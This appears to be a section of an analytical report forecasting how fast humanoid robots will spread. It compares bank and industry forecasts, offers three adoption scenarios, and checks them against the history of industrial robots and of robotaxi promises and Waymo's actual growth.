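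One robot per worker is an arbitrary definition of a full market, though. If factories will eventually want 10 million robots, they already have half of them, but if they will want 50 million, they have only 10%. Likewise, nobody can know when humanoids have reached 1% of their market until the size of that market is clear.

The car is probably the closest match for a household humanoid. It was expensive and could injure people, and owners needed mechanics and fuel before they could rely on it. Industrial robots are similar in cost and in the need to prove reliable, but their buyers were companies with engineers. Colour television was also expensive, but a bad picture hurt nobody. The robot vacuum is the only home robot with a mass market, but it is the weakest match because it is cheap and does little damage when it fails. In 2024, suppliers reported selling about 19.5 million robots for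 domestic tasks but only 536 for care at home. The IFR notes that care robots have to cope with less structured surroundings.

### What could bend the curve

*Production.* With a ceiling of 1 billion, makers in the example would have to add about 24 million robots in the tenth year. In the third quarter of 2026 they shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year. Makers of industrial robots, after about six decades in business, install a little over 600,000 a year. Robot vacuums sell in the tens of millions, but they have only a few small motors each. A humanoid has dozens of powered joints, so a shortage of one type of gearbox could hold back several makers at once. Kaldasch (2011) combined a Bass-type model with limits on supply and found that shortages at launch cause lost sales and slow the product's spread. Imitation was strongest when many units were available at the start and output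 rose quickly, since people can't easily copy neighbours who are still waiting for the product.

*Price against wages.* A $30,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for three years costs $5 an hour, before repairs, electricity and supervision. If it works at half a person's speed, it costs $10 to do what a person does in an hour. If it also wears out after one year, that rises to $30. Local wages therefore matter as much as the robot's price. The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted a US government analyst who said robots had caught on faster in Japan and Germany because workers there were scarcer and more expensive.

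A sales forecast can be a poor forecast of exposure, because the number of robots in use also depends on how long they last. Once sales level off, that number settles at yearly sales multiplied by average life. At a million sales a year, it would be 10 million if robots last ten years but only 3 million if they last three. Zaccone and colleagues expect early generations of humanoids to fail young. The number in use can even shrink while sales continue. In Japan, which had installed over 60,000 industrial robots in 1990 alone, companies retired more robots in 1998 than they installed, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*. Worldwide, the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2024 even though installations were 2% below their 2022 peak, Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports.

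According to a New Atlas article on robot sales in 2004, companies did not invest faster in profitable robots because a robot is not something to buy "over the counter". The buyer needs technical skills and a thorough understanding of its own production process. Households have neither. The IFR still lists high training and maintenance costs among the obstacles for humanoids, along with safety standards and the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry.

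A home robot that attempts 20 chores a day fails twice a day if its success rate is 90%, once every five days at 99%, and once every 50 days at 99.9%. Few people would keep the first robot, but many might want the third. Demand could therefore stay low for years and then jump when robots become reliable enough, and forecasters couldn't tell from earlier sales figures how reliable that is. This is the main reason to think a smooth adoption curve could be too low.

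### What the record of similar cases adds

Reference-class forecasting starts with what happened in similar cases, then considers how the new case differs. For robots, the best-documented case is the American boom of the early 1980s. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, tried to correct what they saw as wild press claims, including a prediction of 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. They estimated that American factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and would have between 50,000 and 100,000 by 1990. The industry's trade association expected 75,000 to 100,000, and the most optimistic experts expected 150,000.

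The count in 1991 was 37,000, according to the Los Angeles Times, so even the low end of a forecast by two sceptics was too high. The total reached 53,000 around the end of 1994, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), and about 158,000 in 2005, according to Assembly's *Robotics industry had a record 2005*. It therefore reached the experts' most optimistic figure about 15 years late. The boom had faded well before 1990. *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* shows that the value of shipments by American makers fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, while imports doubled. The combined value of shipments and imports rose only about 6% over those five years.

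Later forecasts from the United Nations and the IFR had a mixed record. They predicted that the world's stock of industrial robots would pass 830,000 by the end of 1997, but it was only 743,000 at the end of 1999. IFR (2020) forecast almost 4 million by 2022, and a count in The Robot Report implies that the actual number was about 3.9 million. That forecast was easier, since 2.7 million robots were already at work in 2019.

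The growth rates of earlier machines give a rough check on the example. If 50,000 humanoids increased at the rate industrial robots did between 1982 and 1993, there would be about 490,000 after ten years. At the long-run growth rate of household robot sales, there would be about 1 million, and at the growth rate of American cars between 1908 and 1915, about 1.3 million. All three are far below the 8 to 49 million that yearly doubling would produce. Colour television came closest to doubling, growing nearly 80% a year as it spread from 1% to 10% of homes.

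This reference class may be too optimistic, because it includes only products that eventually succeeded. It may also be too pessimistic, because humanoid adoption is currently growing faster than any of these rates, and a software update can improve every robot already sold, which was never true of a 1908 car. Still, sustained doubling for ten years looks more like a high case than a central one.

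Over the next five years, the number of humanoids depends heavily on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling. At the early growth rate of industrial robots, 50,000 humanoids would become about 156,000 in five years. If the number doubled every year, it would reach about 1.4 million or more. People can measure the growth rate as robots spread, unlike the ceiling, provided that makers report how many robots are still in use as well as how many they have shipped.

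## What do published forecasts say, and why do they disagree?

Published forecasts of humanoid robot shipments in 2035 range from just over 700,000 to 10 million. Most come from investment banks, whose analysts have raised their figures several times since 2023. Shipments have exceeded some forecasts, but mainly because laboratories, performers and data-collection centres bought robots. The forecasts for the 2030s depend on demand from factories, shops and homes.

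### The forecasts side by side

Bank of America has the highest forecast for 2035. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts annual shipments rising from 90,000 in 2026 to 10 million in 2035. Goldman Sachs' forecast was still much lower in February, according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026). In late August its analysts raised their 2035 figure from 1.4 million to 6.5 million, as 龙 reports in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. The lowest forecast is from the research firm Interact Analysis, which doesn't expect a commercial turning point until 2032, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). The parts maker Schaeffler expects sales of a million a year by 2030, according to *Goldman Sachs* (2026), from the investor feed Equity research.

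Morgan Stanley's long-range forecasts estimate the number of robots in use. Humanoid Guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050* gives about 13 million for 2035, and Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) gives just over a billion for 2050. The bank also forecasts yearly shipments for China, and it raised that forecast in June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026).

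| Forecaster and date | What the figure counts | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, March 2026 | yearly shipments | 290,000 | 1.2 million | 10 million | – |
| Goldman Sachs, before August 2026 | yearly shipments | 76,000 | 256,000 | 1.4 million | – |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | yearly shipments | – | 890,000 | 6.5 million | – |
| Schaeffler, July 2026 | yearly shipments | – | 1 million | – | – |
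| Interact Analysis, May 2026 | yearly shipments | – | – | over 700,000 | – |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | yearly shipments, China | – | 446,000 | – | – |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | installed base | – | – | 13 million | 1 billion (2050) |
| | in workplaces | – | – | – | 930 million (2050) |
| | in homes | – | – | – | 80 million (2050) |
| Bank of America, March 2026 | installed base | – | – | – | 300 million (2040), 3 billion (2060) |
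| | in workplaces | – | – | – | about 1 billion (2060) |
| | in homes | – | – | – | about 2 billion (2060) |

Comparing yearly shipments with the number of robots in use requires assuming how long robots last. In *Humanoid Robot*, a Goldman Sachs report, Du and Isayama (2024) assumed five years. On that assumption, Bank of America's yearly shipment figures add up to 26 million robots in use at the end of 2035, twice Morgan Stanley's figure.

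The worldwide forecasts for 2030 are close together, at around a million shipments. Their agreement may be only weak evidence that they are right, because analysts can read each other's reports and question the same suppliers. Schaeffler also describes its forecast of a million as a thirtyfold increase on 2025, which implies about 33,000 sales that year, roughly twice what the research firms counted.

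The banks disagree most about homes. Part of the gap between 80 million and 2 billion comes from the ten extra years in Bank of America's forecast, but much of it seems to come from price. Morgan Stanley expects a humanoid to cost $50,000 in rich countries even in 2050. At that price, it expects about 10% of American households to own one, from 3% of those earning $50,000 to $75,000 a year to 33% of those earning over $200,000. Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese-built humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, and assumes about 0.7 robots per household in its long-run forecast.

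Morgan Stanley predicted a robot price of about $150,000 for 2028, which already looks out of date because 1X sells NEO for $20,000. NEO still relies on remote operators, though, so nobody knows yet what a robot that can manage a household alone will cost.

Bank of America's split between homes and workplaces has also changed. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) gave homes 32% of the long-run total and services 65%, while the 2026 edition gives homes 62%. The 2025 edition probably has two labels swapped. At 0.7 robots per household, even today's roughly two billion households would own 1.4 billion robots, which is nearly half of the 3 billion total and well above 32%.

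### Who benefits from a high forecast

Almost every forecaster in the table has a commercial interest in robots. Schaeffler wants more than 10% of the market for humanoid parts. Interact Analysis sells market research to industry. Goldman Sachs warns in its 2024 report that it does business with companies its analysts cover. Across all industries, it had recently provided investment banking services to 62% of the companies its analysts rated "buy" and 44% of those rated "sell". When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China in June, it also raised its target price for shares in Leaderdrive, a maker of precision robot parts, from 269 to 464 yuan.

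Academic work doesn't provide a fully independent check. Zaccone and colleagues, for example, fitted their growth formula to a bank's forecast.

These interests don't seem to have made every short-term forecast too high, since Morgan Stanley's first two forecasts for China in 2026 were too low. They could have more effect on forecasts for 2050, because nobody can check those against an actual count for decades.

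### How earlier forecasts did

In April 2025, Bank of America's analysts predicted that makers would ship 18,000 humanoids that year. Later counts ranged from 13,000 (Omdia, cited in Sun 2026) to nearly 18,000 (IDC). The forecast was good, although a third of the year had already passed when they made it. They were less accurate about the buyers, because they expected robots to start in factories and logistics, but most went to laboratories, shows and data-collection centres.

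Scores for the 2026 forecasts are provisional. The last column below uses Counterpoint's count of 38,000 robots for the first nine months and assumes that Chinese makers shipped 95% of them, the share IDC found for the first half.

| Forecast for 2026 | Date | Number | Needed in the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, world | February | 51,000 | 13,000 |
| Bank of America, world | March | 90,000 | 52,000 |
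| Goldman Sachs, world | August | 75,000 | 37,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, China | start of the year | 14,000 | already passed |
| Morgan Stanley, China | January | 28,000 | already passed |
| Morgan Stanley, China | June | 50,000 | 14,000 |
| TrendForce, output in China | August | over 100,000 | 64,000 |

If makers match or somewhat exceed the third quarter's 16,000 in the fourth quarter, the year will end at around 55,000 to 60,000. Goldman's February forecast would then be slightly low, and its August revision less accurate. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 looks unattainable on Counterpoint's count, but not if the Chinese industry committee's count of 40,000 in the first half is right.

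Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50,000 robots is on track if it covers everything that Chinese makers sell. If it covers only sales inside China, sales there would have to reach about 20,000 in the fourth quarter to meet it. The bank excludes prototypes and robots that makers use themselves. *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026), from the research firm TrendForce, forecasts output, which can exceed shipments if robots pile up in warehouses.

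Tesla's targets have done much worse. In June 2024, Elon Musk expected one or two thousand Optimus robots to be working in Tesla's factories in 2025, according to Electrek (2026). In January 2025, Musk said the internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 that year, and he was confident that several thousand would be doing useful things by year's end. By March the target was about 5,000, according to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker* (2026). In October, Tesla backed away from a goal of 50,000 for 2026, according to Sun's *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (2025).

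Outside estimates of Tesla's 2025 total range from 150 to about 800, so the January plan was at least twelve times too high. In January 2026, Musk admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in the factories.

Musk has since become much more cautious. Optimus has more than 10,000 unique parts, none of which had been mass-produced before, and he told investors that output would move as fast as the "slowest, dumbest part", Electrek reports. Tesla no longer says when volume production will begin, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*. Part of Musk's pay depends on delivering a million of these robots within a decade, which gives his caution some credibility.

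The banks, by contrast, have raised their long-range forecasts. Goldman's first report forecast about 300,000 shipments for 2035, judging by the size of the later increase. Goldman raised that to 1.4 million in January 2024 and 6.5 million in August 2026, a roughly twentyfold increase in under four years. Bank of America raised its 2030 forecast from 400,000 to 1 million and then 1.2 million, and Morgan Stanley raised its 2030 forecast for China from 262,000 to 446,000.

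But Goldman's dates for useful work seem to have slipped. In 2024, its analysts thought humanoids could pay for themselves in factories between 2024 and 2027 and in consumer uses between 2028 and 2031. 东方财富网's *高盛：具身智能行业或在2030—2035年迎商业化拐点* (2026) reports that they now describe 2027 to 2029 as a trial period for industrial and commercial uses and expect large-scale commercial use between 2030 and 2035. Humanoids would hardly need three more years of trials if they were about to pay for themselves in factories, although paying for themselves and selling at scale are different tests.

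Buyers are using humanoids very differently from what the bank assumed in its 2024 estimate of demand. Du and Isayama calculated that if humanoids replaced 5% to 15% of workers in car manufacturing and several dangerous occupations, the world could use 1.1 to 3.5 million of them. Coal mining accounted for about 45% of that demand. In Counterpoint's breakdown of actual uses, mining and everything else outside the main groups together make up at most 3%.

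### Why robots could spread quickly

*Hardware is getting cheaper.* Bank of America's analysts estimated that the parts for a Chinese-built humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, and they forecast a cost of less than $17,000 in 2030. tech360.tv reports that Chinese production costs for robot parts should fall 16% in 2026. Five years of falls at that rate would bring the cost down to about $14,600, so the bank's forecast is plausible. Goldman's analysts had expected costs to fall 15% to 20% a year, but they fell about 40% in 2023.

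*Robots are learning faster than forecasters expected.* Du and Isayama wrote that progress in AI surprised them more than anything else in 2023, and they brought forward their date for consumer uses by two to four years. Evidence from 2026 supports them on single tasks. TrendForce reported that Xiaomi's robot reached 98% success at fastening screws in a car factory, about the same as the phone-packing fleet after training. But at one screw a minute, that rate would still mean more than one failure an hour.

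Figure's robots did much worse in unfamiliar homes, but training on a single dataset of human behaviour had already raised their success rate about sixfold. If further training cut their 44% failure rate by a factor of twelve, as it did for phone packing, they would fail at about one chore in 27. An improvement that large is far from certain, because the phone-packing robots practised one job and every home is different.

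*China can build robots in large numbers.* Sheng Zhong, a Morgan Stanley analyst, cites policy support and feedback from suppliers as reasons to expect faster adoption there. Beijing has told local governments to give robot start-ups cheap land and offices, and has pushed banks to lend to these companies. The rise in shipments supports this argument more clearly than any other. It is weaker evidence of demand, because subsidised companies can build more robots than customers want. After a research trip to Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley itself warned of excessive competition and eventual overcapacity, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

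*AI could speed up robotics research itself.* Bank of America leaves this out of its five reasons for growth, which are better AI models, cheaper hardware, supply chains shared with electric cars, labour shortages and easier deployment. If AI systems take over much of the work of writing control software, building simulations and diagnosing failed trials, robots could become reliable sooner than past progress suggests. Physical testing would still limit the pace, because someone has to watch a robot do thousands of chores to find out whether it fails once in a thousand.

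### Why they could spread slowly

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, has called Musk's vision of domestic robots "pure fantasy thinking" (Lichtenberg, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, 2026). Brooks predicts that successful robots will have wheels and won't look human. If he is right, forecasts for humanoids could be far too high even if general-purpose robots spread widely. The difference may not matter much for safety, because a wheeled robot with two arms can also leave a burner on.

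Dexterity is a problem for robots of either shape. Bank of America's analysts acknowledge that developers have too little good data on handling objects and that human-level dexterity and improvisation are hard to reproduce. The 2026 results fit this view fairly well, since the highest success rates come from fixed jobs in workplaces.

Poor reliability could also hold back sales to factories. The same analysts say current humanoids are too fragile, and too expensive to maintain, for round-the-clock industrial work. Yet in its 2025 forecast of 3 billion robots, the bank assumed that each industrial robot would replace 2.5 workers, which presumably requires it to work several shifts. In its payback calculation, Goldman assumed that a robot would be twice as efficient as a person. There is little evidence for either assumption, because no one has published figures for hourly output, even for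 Agility's long-running warehouse deployment. If robots work more slowly than assumed, a company would need more of them for the same job but would have less reason to buy any.

Safety rules may add further delay. Bank of America's analysts say that standards for humanoids working beside people are still being developed, which slows approval for industrial use. Figure's robot at BMW worked behind barriers. Humanoids already guide visitors among crowds at the Chimelong theme park, but that work involves less force and fewer hazards than lifting car parts or cooking.

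Demand could also weaken once the first buyers have what they need. A laboratory may want five humanoids and a rental company fifty, but neither will keep doubling its order every year. Interact Analysis attributes current sales to small deployments, subsidies and strategic partnerships rather than to robots that do enough work to justify their cost. The Next Web cites a market study in which only a minority of buyers were satisfied.

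Counterpoint, cited by Bank of America, forecasts that logistics, car making and other manufacturing will account for 72% of installations in 2027. They accounted for about 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple in about a year and a half for the forecast to be right.

Even a successful product may take time to become common. Musk, who is usually optimistic, told investors that anything with an entirely new supply chain grows along "a stretched S-curve", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Just Told Investors to Be (Really) Patient With Optimus* (2026). Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley expects adoption to stay relatively slow until the mid-2030s and thinks a humanoid that can do a wide range of household tasks is about a decade away.

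### Three scenarios

The scenarios below start from 50,000 humanoids in use in late 2026, on the assumption that about 7,000 of the 57,000 shipped have broken down or gone into storage.

| Scenario | Growth per year | g | In use, late 2030 | In use, late 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 0.34 | 190,000 | 1.0 million |
| Central | 70% | 0.53 | 420,000 | 5.9 million |
| Fast | 100% | 0.69 | 800,000 | 26 million |

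In the slow scenario, laboratories, performers and data-collection centres soon have most of the robots they want, and shipments stay near the recent pace of 64,000 a year until 2030. If robots last three years, about 190,000 will be in use in 2030. Growth continues because factories and warehouses begin to buy in the early 2030s, around the time Interact Analysis expects. American cars spread at about this rate between 1908 and 1915. The total for 2035 is lower than Interact's already cautious forecast implies.

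In the central scenario, robots become reliable at a growing list of repetitive jobs in warehouses, factories and shops, but remain too unreliable for most homes until the 2030s. Growth is a little slower than colour television's in its early years. It is also slower than the roughly 85% a year needed to reach Morgan Stanley's forecast of 13 million robots in 2035, because so much of the current demand comes from buyers who don't need a robot to do useful work. If 8% of the robots were in homes by 2035, the share Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2050, there would be about 470,000 home robots.

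In the *fast* scenario, AI speeds up robotics research, hardware costs keep falling, and robots can do ordinary chores dependably by about 2030. The number in use doubles every year and ends up close to the number implied by Bank of America's shipment forecast. Makers would have to add about 13 million robots in the final year, more than 200 times as many as they now ship in a year.

The growth rates are averages over nine years, and growth will probably be faster in the first year. Another 64,000 shipments would more than double the number of humanoids in use by late 2027, even if shipments then stopped growing. Until 2028, it may therefore be hard to tell from total sales which scenario is under way. The mix of buyers could be more informative. If factories and warehouses are still buying less than a fifth of humanoids at the end of 2027, the slow scenario would look more likely than the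 central one, even after a record year for shipments.

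## How fast did robotaxis spread compared with what was promised?

There are still far fewer robotaxis than their makers promised, and they arrived later. Between 2015 and 2020, several companies said that driverless fleets were only a few years away. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, is the American leader and had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. But it grew very quickly once it could run cars without drivers. Its total driverless miles rose from one million in January 2023 to 271 million in June 2026.

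### Promises and delivery

| Company and date | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2015 | Project leader Chris Urmson wanted the technology ready before his 11-year-old son could get a licence, in about four and a half years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | First paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat |
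| Uber, 2016 (internal plan) | 75,000 self-driving cars by 2019 | No driverless service of its own; agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Agreed to sell its self-driving unit in April 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A commercial service at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its Cruise unit first charged for driverless rides in June 2022; GM stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
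| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million rides a day | About 4,000 cars of all models in October 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |

Some of these promises were to launch a first service. Waymo missed Urmson's date by about a year, GM was about three years late, and Tesla was more than seven.

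Promises about fleet size were much less accurate. Waymo reportedly now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the same number it announced in 2018 for the early 2020s. Tesla is still far short of the million it promised. A single driverless car in a sunny suburb shows that the technology works there, but a large fleet also has to work in many other places and attract enough paying riders.

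At least some of the optimism was probably sincere. Most of the companies had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted investors or publicity, but Uber's figure comes from an internal plan that surfaced in a lawsuit. The table may also overstate the error, because people remember bold promises better than cautious ones.

The same distinction matters for humanoids. A forecaster could be nearly right about when the first household robot will work unaided and still be off by a factor of ten on how many there will be five years later.

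### Waymo's miles

Rider-only miles are miles that a robotaxi drives with no human behind the wheel. In the table, the doubling time is how long the total would take to double at its growth rate since the previous row. For 2026, the last two columns leave out Atlanta, which Waymo first included in its March total.

| Through | Total miles (millions) | Added per quarter (millions) | Doubling time of total (months) |
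|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 | – | – |
| October 2023 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| June 2024 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| December 2024 | 50 | 13.9 | 5.1 |
| March 2025 | 71 | 21 | 5.9 |
| June 2025 | 96 | 25 | 6.9 |
| September 2025 | 127 | 31 | 7.4 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 43.7 | 7.0 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 44.5 | 9.0 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 47.5 | 10.4 |

The first million miles come from Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, and the 7.1 million figure comes from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The June 2024 figure is from The Verge Today and fits the 25.3 million that NBC Bay Area reported for the end of July. The next two totals are from Carrier Management (2025). The June 2025 total is from EVMagz, and the September total is from Shahan's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*.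 The last three are from Waymo's safety page, which also cites a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles through January 2025, a figure that fits the series.

Total mileage doubled about every three months in 2023 but would have taken ten months to double at its spring 2026 pace. Part of this slowdown is arithmetic, because a company that drives the same distance every quarter takes longer and longer to double its total. Quarterly mileage is a better test of whether the service is still growing.

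By that test, growth slowed sharply in 2026. Waymo drove 75% more miles in the last quarter of 2025 than it had two quarters earlier. Over the next two quarters, mileage in the same four metropolitan areas rose by only 9%. At that rate, quarterly mileage would take about four years to double.

Waymo's published total rose by about 50 million miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026, compared with 44 million in the quarter before, which makes the slowdown easy to miss. But the March total included 5.4 million miles from Atlanta, some of which Waymo's cars had presumably driven before 2026.

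The totals also leave out Waymo's newest cities, which makes the slowdown look worse than it was. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures that put about 700 of Waymo's 3,800 or more cars outside the five areas Waymo counts in September 2026. If all 700 had already been on the road in the spring and had driven as much as the others, they would have added about 11 million miles a quarter. Growth over the half-year would then have been at most about 40%, well below 75%. Waymo also reported driving over 4 million miles a week in both March and June, which suggests a pause.

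Growth also varied by city. In Phoenix, where Waymo has driven the most miles overall, it averaged 11.1 million miles a quarter in the second half of 2025 and 11.8 million in the first half of 2026. Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area each reached about 15 million in the second quarter of 2026, up roughly a tenth from the first. Robotaxi growth may therefore level off in one city after another, in which case the national total depends on how quickly Waymo starts service in new cities. Or Phoenix may have grown slowly only because Waymo sent its new cars elsewhere.

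Driving picked up again in the third quarter, at least in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state filings that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles there, 18% more than in the second quarter. But 47.9% of those miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1%. Fewer than 1 million of the roughly 5 million extra miles were driven with a passenger. Empty miles still count as exposure for many failures, because an empty car can hit a pedestrian, but they are a poor sign of demand.

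In late October, Alphabet's chief executive said that Waymo had passed 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). This doesn't show whether growth has recovered, because California's third-quarter driving alone would have taken the June total past 300 million.

### Rides and cars

Growth in rides slowed before growth in miles. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. In September 2025, eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that growth to a million rides a week by early 2026. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) put the number at just over 400,000 in February 2026. From April 2025 to February 2026, the doubling time was more than a year. The extrapolation was more than double the actual number within a few months, even though it was based on two years of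 good data from a real service.

Robotaxi rides in California reached a record 1,528,823 in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier. If the number of humanoids grew at that rate, it would fall between the slow and central scenarios. Over the whole third quarter, however, rides fell 3% from the second quarter, to 4.08 million, because July and August were weak. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with a pause in Waymo's freeway driving that lasted until the end of July.

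No equally detailed count exists for the whole country. California has roughly 56% of Waymo's cars, so if cars elsewhere were as busy as those there, Waymo gave about 640,000 rides a week in September. That is around 90,000 a day, or 9% of the million a day it spoke of in 2018. Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month is much higher, but it starts from 1.4 million in the Bay Area alone, which is more than the monthly average for all of California in the third quarter.

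Waymo's fleet may be about to grow much faster. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that the company intends to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. It wants to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026). Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks and then add 12,000 cars in a year.

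If each car kept driving as much as in spring 2026, 20,000 cars would cover about 330 million miles a quarter. That is more than Waymo drove in total up to June 2026, so failures too rare to have appeared so far could start to appear within months.

The plan deserves more trust than the promises of 2018, because Waymo now has a working service and a new $5 billion loan to help pay for the cars. But there are good reasons to expect a delay. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan, companies have often missed their targets for fleet size, and Waymo's cars already drive nearly half of their California miles without passengers. Waymo will need many more riders, probably in new cities, to keep five times as many cars busy.

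### The other companies

Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Waymo covers that distance in about two and a half weeks. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, adds that Tesla did not explain whether the total includes supervised driving or testing before paid rides began. If it does, the gap between Tesla and Waymo is even larger. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, was running only in Austin and Dallas at the time, with Miami due on 10 December.

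Amazon's Zoox also designed its own vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. In July 2025, Carrier Management reported that Zoox was still testing and planned a commercial launch in Las Vegas that year. It opened there in September with free rides. Federal safety standards assume a human driver, so Zoox needed an exemption for this design before it could charge passengers.

The closest match to Waymo is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week. Waymo averaged about 290,000 a week over all of 2025. So by late 2025, two companies with different regulators and suppliers had reached a similar size in different countries. This makes it less likely that the slow start was due to something specific to Waymo or American law.

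### What set the pace

For most of the years covered by the promises, the main obstacle was that the technology was not yet safe enough to operate without a human driver. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020 but did not reach a million miles until January 2023. Since then, several other things have limited growth.

Waymo expands city by city. It maps the streets in detail, tests its cars on them, and then opens a limited area to a limited number of riders. Its Las Vegas area covered 24 square miles in October 2026, when it added the airport, according to Waymo (2026). Its Phoenix area covers 350 square miles. This approach is slow, but it lets Waymo choose which streets its cars will drive on and study them first.

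Some states also require permits. California regulators approved a large expansion in mid-August 2026, after which the area in Waymo's filings grew from five counties to 18. Waymo launched in San Diego on 1 September, about two weeks after the approval, which suggests that the permit was one of the last obstacles there. But permits don't explain where Waymo is biggest, since California has more than half of its cars even though it regulates robotaxis more strictly than Arizona does.

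The supply of vehicles has also affected how fast robotaxis spread. Waymo fits sensors and computers to other makers' vehicles at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, where it is now increasing production of a new version of its Ojai van. But a shortage of cars was probably not the main limit in California in the summer of 2026. Hubbard's possible explanations for the empty miles include a fleet that had grown faster than demand, preparation for new areas, and disruption from the freeway pause.

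Robotaxis also need remote workers, whom a car can ask for advice when it meets something it can't interpret. Waymo's cars in California stopped for help 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the amount of help grew as fast as the driving. At that rate, 20,000 cars would need help around 17,000 times a day. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, likewise points out that the expansion will require more remote staff.

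Growth on this scale is expensive, and few companies could pay for it. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Hong reports that Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February, before taking out its loan in October. Carrier Management reports that many robotaxi companies, including Cruise, shut down because of high costs, tight regulation and federal investigations.

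The effect of public opinion is harder to judge. The Verge Today describes polls showing that support for autonomous vehicles is falling and hostility is growing, but weekly rides still grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025. Hostility probably matters more by influencing politicians and regulators than by driving away customers, since a company can fill its cars with the minority who like them.

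### What carries over to homes and factories

The biggest difference between robotaxis and home robots is that a home robot needs nothing like the permit California requires for a robotaxi service. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve ordinary household products before they go on sale. In the European Union, a maker must show that a machine meets safety requirements, but can then sell it in every member country. If a home robot becomes good enough, its maker could therefore ship it to thousands of towns in the same month.

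A household robot also has no equivalent of Waymo's service area. Waymo's 4,000 cars share the streets of 15 cities, whereas 4,000 home robots would work in about 4,000 different homes, most of which their maker would not have studied. The robot can map the rooms itself, but the map won't show that the toddler likes to sleep behind the sofa. Skipping the slow local preparation would speed up sales but also expose the robots to far more unfamiliar situations early on.

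Factories and warehouses are more like the cities where Waymo operates. Engineers can survey a site, keep people out of the robot's way and add robots gradually. Workplace safety law applies there, and an employer can stop its robots without asking thousands of customers to stop theirs. Preparing each site takes time, so workplace robots will probably spread more slowly than factories could build them.

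Waymo or its partners have to pay for every robotaxi before it earns a fare. The maker of a home robot can pass that cost to the customer, so it could expand without raising billions for a fleet. But people can try a robotaxi for the price of one ride, while a household has to buy or rent a whole robot. Home robot makers also have to convince people that a robot is worth having at all, whereas robotaxis replace something people already buy. And a home robot needs a new supply chain for its joints and hands, while Waymo can start with an ordinary car.

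The need for remote workers applies almost fully to home robots, and it could slow their spread more than it has slowed Waymo's. At city speeds of 15 to 20 miles an hour, a robotaxi that stops for help once every 200 miles does so once every 10 to 14 hours of driving. If home robots were as unreliable as Figure's were in unfamiliar homes, a company that guaranteed finished chores would need a person to step in on almost half of them, and would have to hire operators nearly as fast as it sold robots. If the robots needed help only once a day, this limit would mostly disappear.

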